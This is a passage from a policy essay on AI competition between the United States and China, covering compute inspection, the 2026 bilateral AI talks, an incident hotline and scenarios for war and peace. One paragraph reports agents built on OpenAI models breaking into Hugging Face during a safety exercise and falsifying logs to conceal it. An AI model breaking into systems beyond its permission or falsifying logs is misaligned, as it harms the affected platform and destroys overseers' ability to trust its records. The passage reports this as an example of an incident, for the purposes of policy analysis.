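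Inspection could help. Brundage proposes accounting for how each country uses its computing power. A chip can perform only so many calculations a second, so inspectors could in principle compare what a data centre was capable of with what its owner said it had done. He calls the unexplained remainder "dark compute". The same percentage of dark compute would not reassure both countries equally, because America has far more computing power. If each could leave 10 per cent unexplained, America's hidden capacity would be almost three-quarters of China's entire capacity, on Epoch's figures.

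Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why governments might refuse such inspections. Civilian and military AI often use the same systems, so inspectors thorough enough to detect cheating would also learn military and commercial secrets. They suggest instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. That might reduce misunderstandings about particular weapons, but it would not slow the growth of a general lead in AI.

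Brundage also accepts that, in an extreme case, states might have to threaten force against a country that broke shared safety rules. He distinguishes this from the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because governments would have agreed in advance on what counted as a violation. An attack could still escalate, but the target would at least know how to avoid one.

### The US–China talks of 2026

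American and Chinese officials have started to discuss AI, though not how to slow it down. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to begin an official dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After the two leaders met in Washington in September, their governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

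The incident channel could help stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites reports that in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal it. If runaway agents did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for American sabotage. An early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

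None of the reported agreements limits the American lead or how fast it could grow. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called for joint efforts against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on basic safety rules, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of cooperation without a major breakthrough.

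Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks talks are difficult because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief probably also makes war less likely for now, because a government that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a preventive attack. It could have more reason to attack if it concluded that the gap was about to become permanent.

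### Three possible shapes

The table compares three ways in which the chance of peace between a leader and its strongest rivals might change as the gap widens.

| As the gap widens, peace becomes | Most plausible if | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily more likely | Nobody can prevent the gap, or it opens before anyone tries | The end of great-power rivalry after 1991 | Japan's attack on a much larger economy in 1941 |
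| No more likely after a certain point | Rivals keep secure nuclear arsenals | North Korea's ability to deter far stronger states | None yet, but AI might make arsenals vulnerable |
| Less likely, then more likely | Rivals expect to become helpless and think they can still prevent it | Japan's fear of the growing American fleet | The Soviet Union's peaceful decline |

Wohlforth's logic points to the first shape, but his own definition of unipolarity fits the second at least as well. Once other states can't counterbalance the leader, a larger lead should change little. Secure nuclear arsenals strengthen this argument because they deter a leader with 50 times the output about as well as one with five times.

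The third shape becomes the most plausible if the leader approaches the ability to disarm its rivals. Peace would be least likely if the change came quickly and the rivals thought they had only months to act. The likelihood of peace might hardly fall if the rivals noticed too late to act, or if the leader advanced slowly enough for them to restore their deterrents. Peace would become more likely again only if the leader's advantage lasted, because a leader that expected to lose it would have its own reason to attack.

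A leading state could try to avoid the dip in the likelihood of peace by growing richer while leaving its rivals' nuclear forces secure. It would have to convince them that it was not developing the means to find their submarines or disable their command systems, which would be hard because much of the same AI would have civilian uses. It would also have to give up decisive strategic advantage, at least over countries with nuclear weapons.
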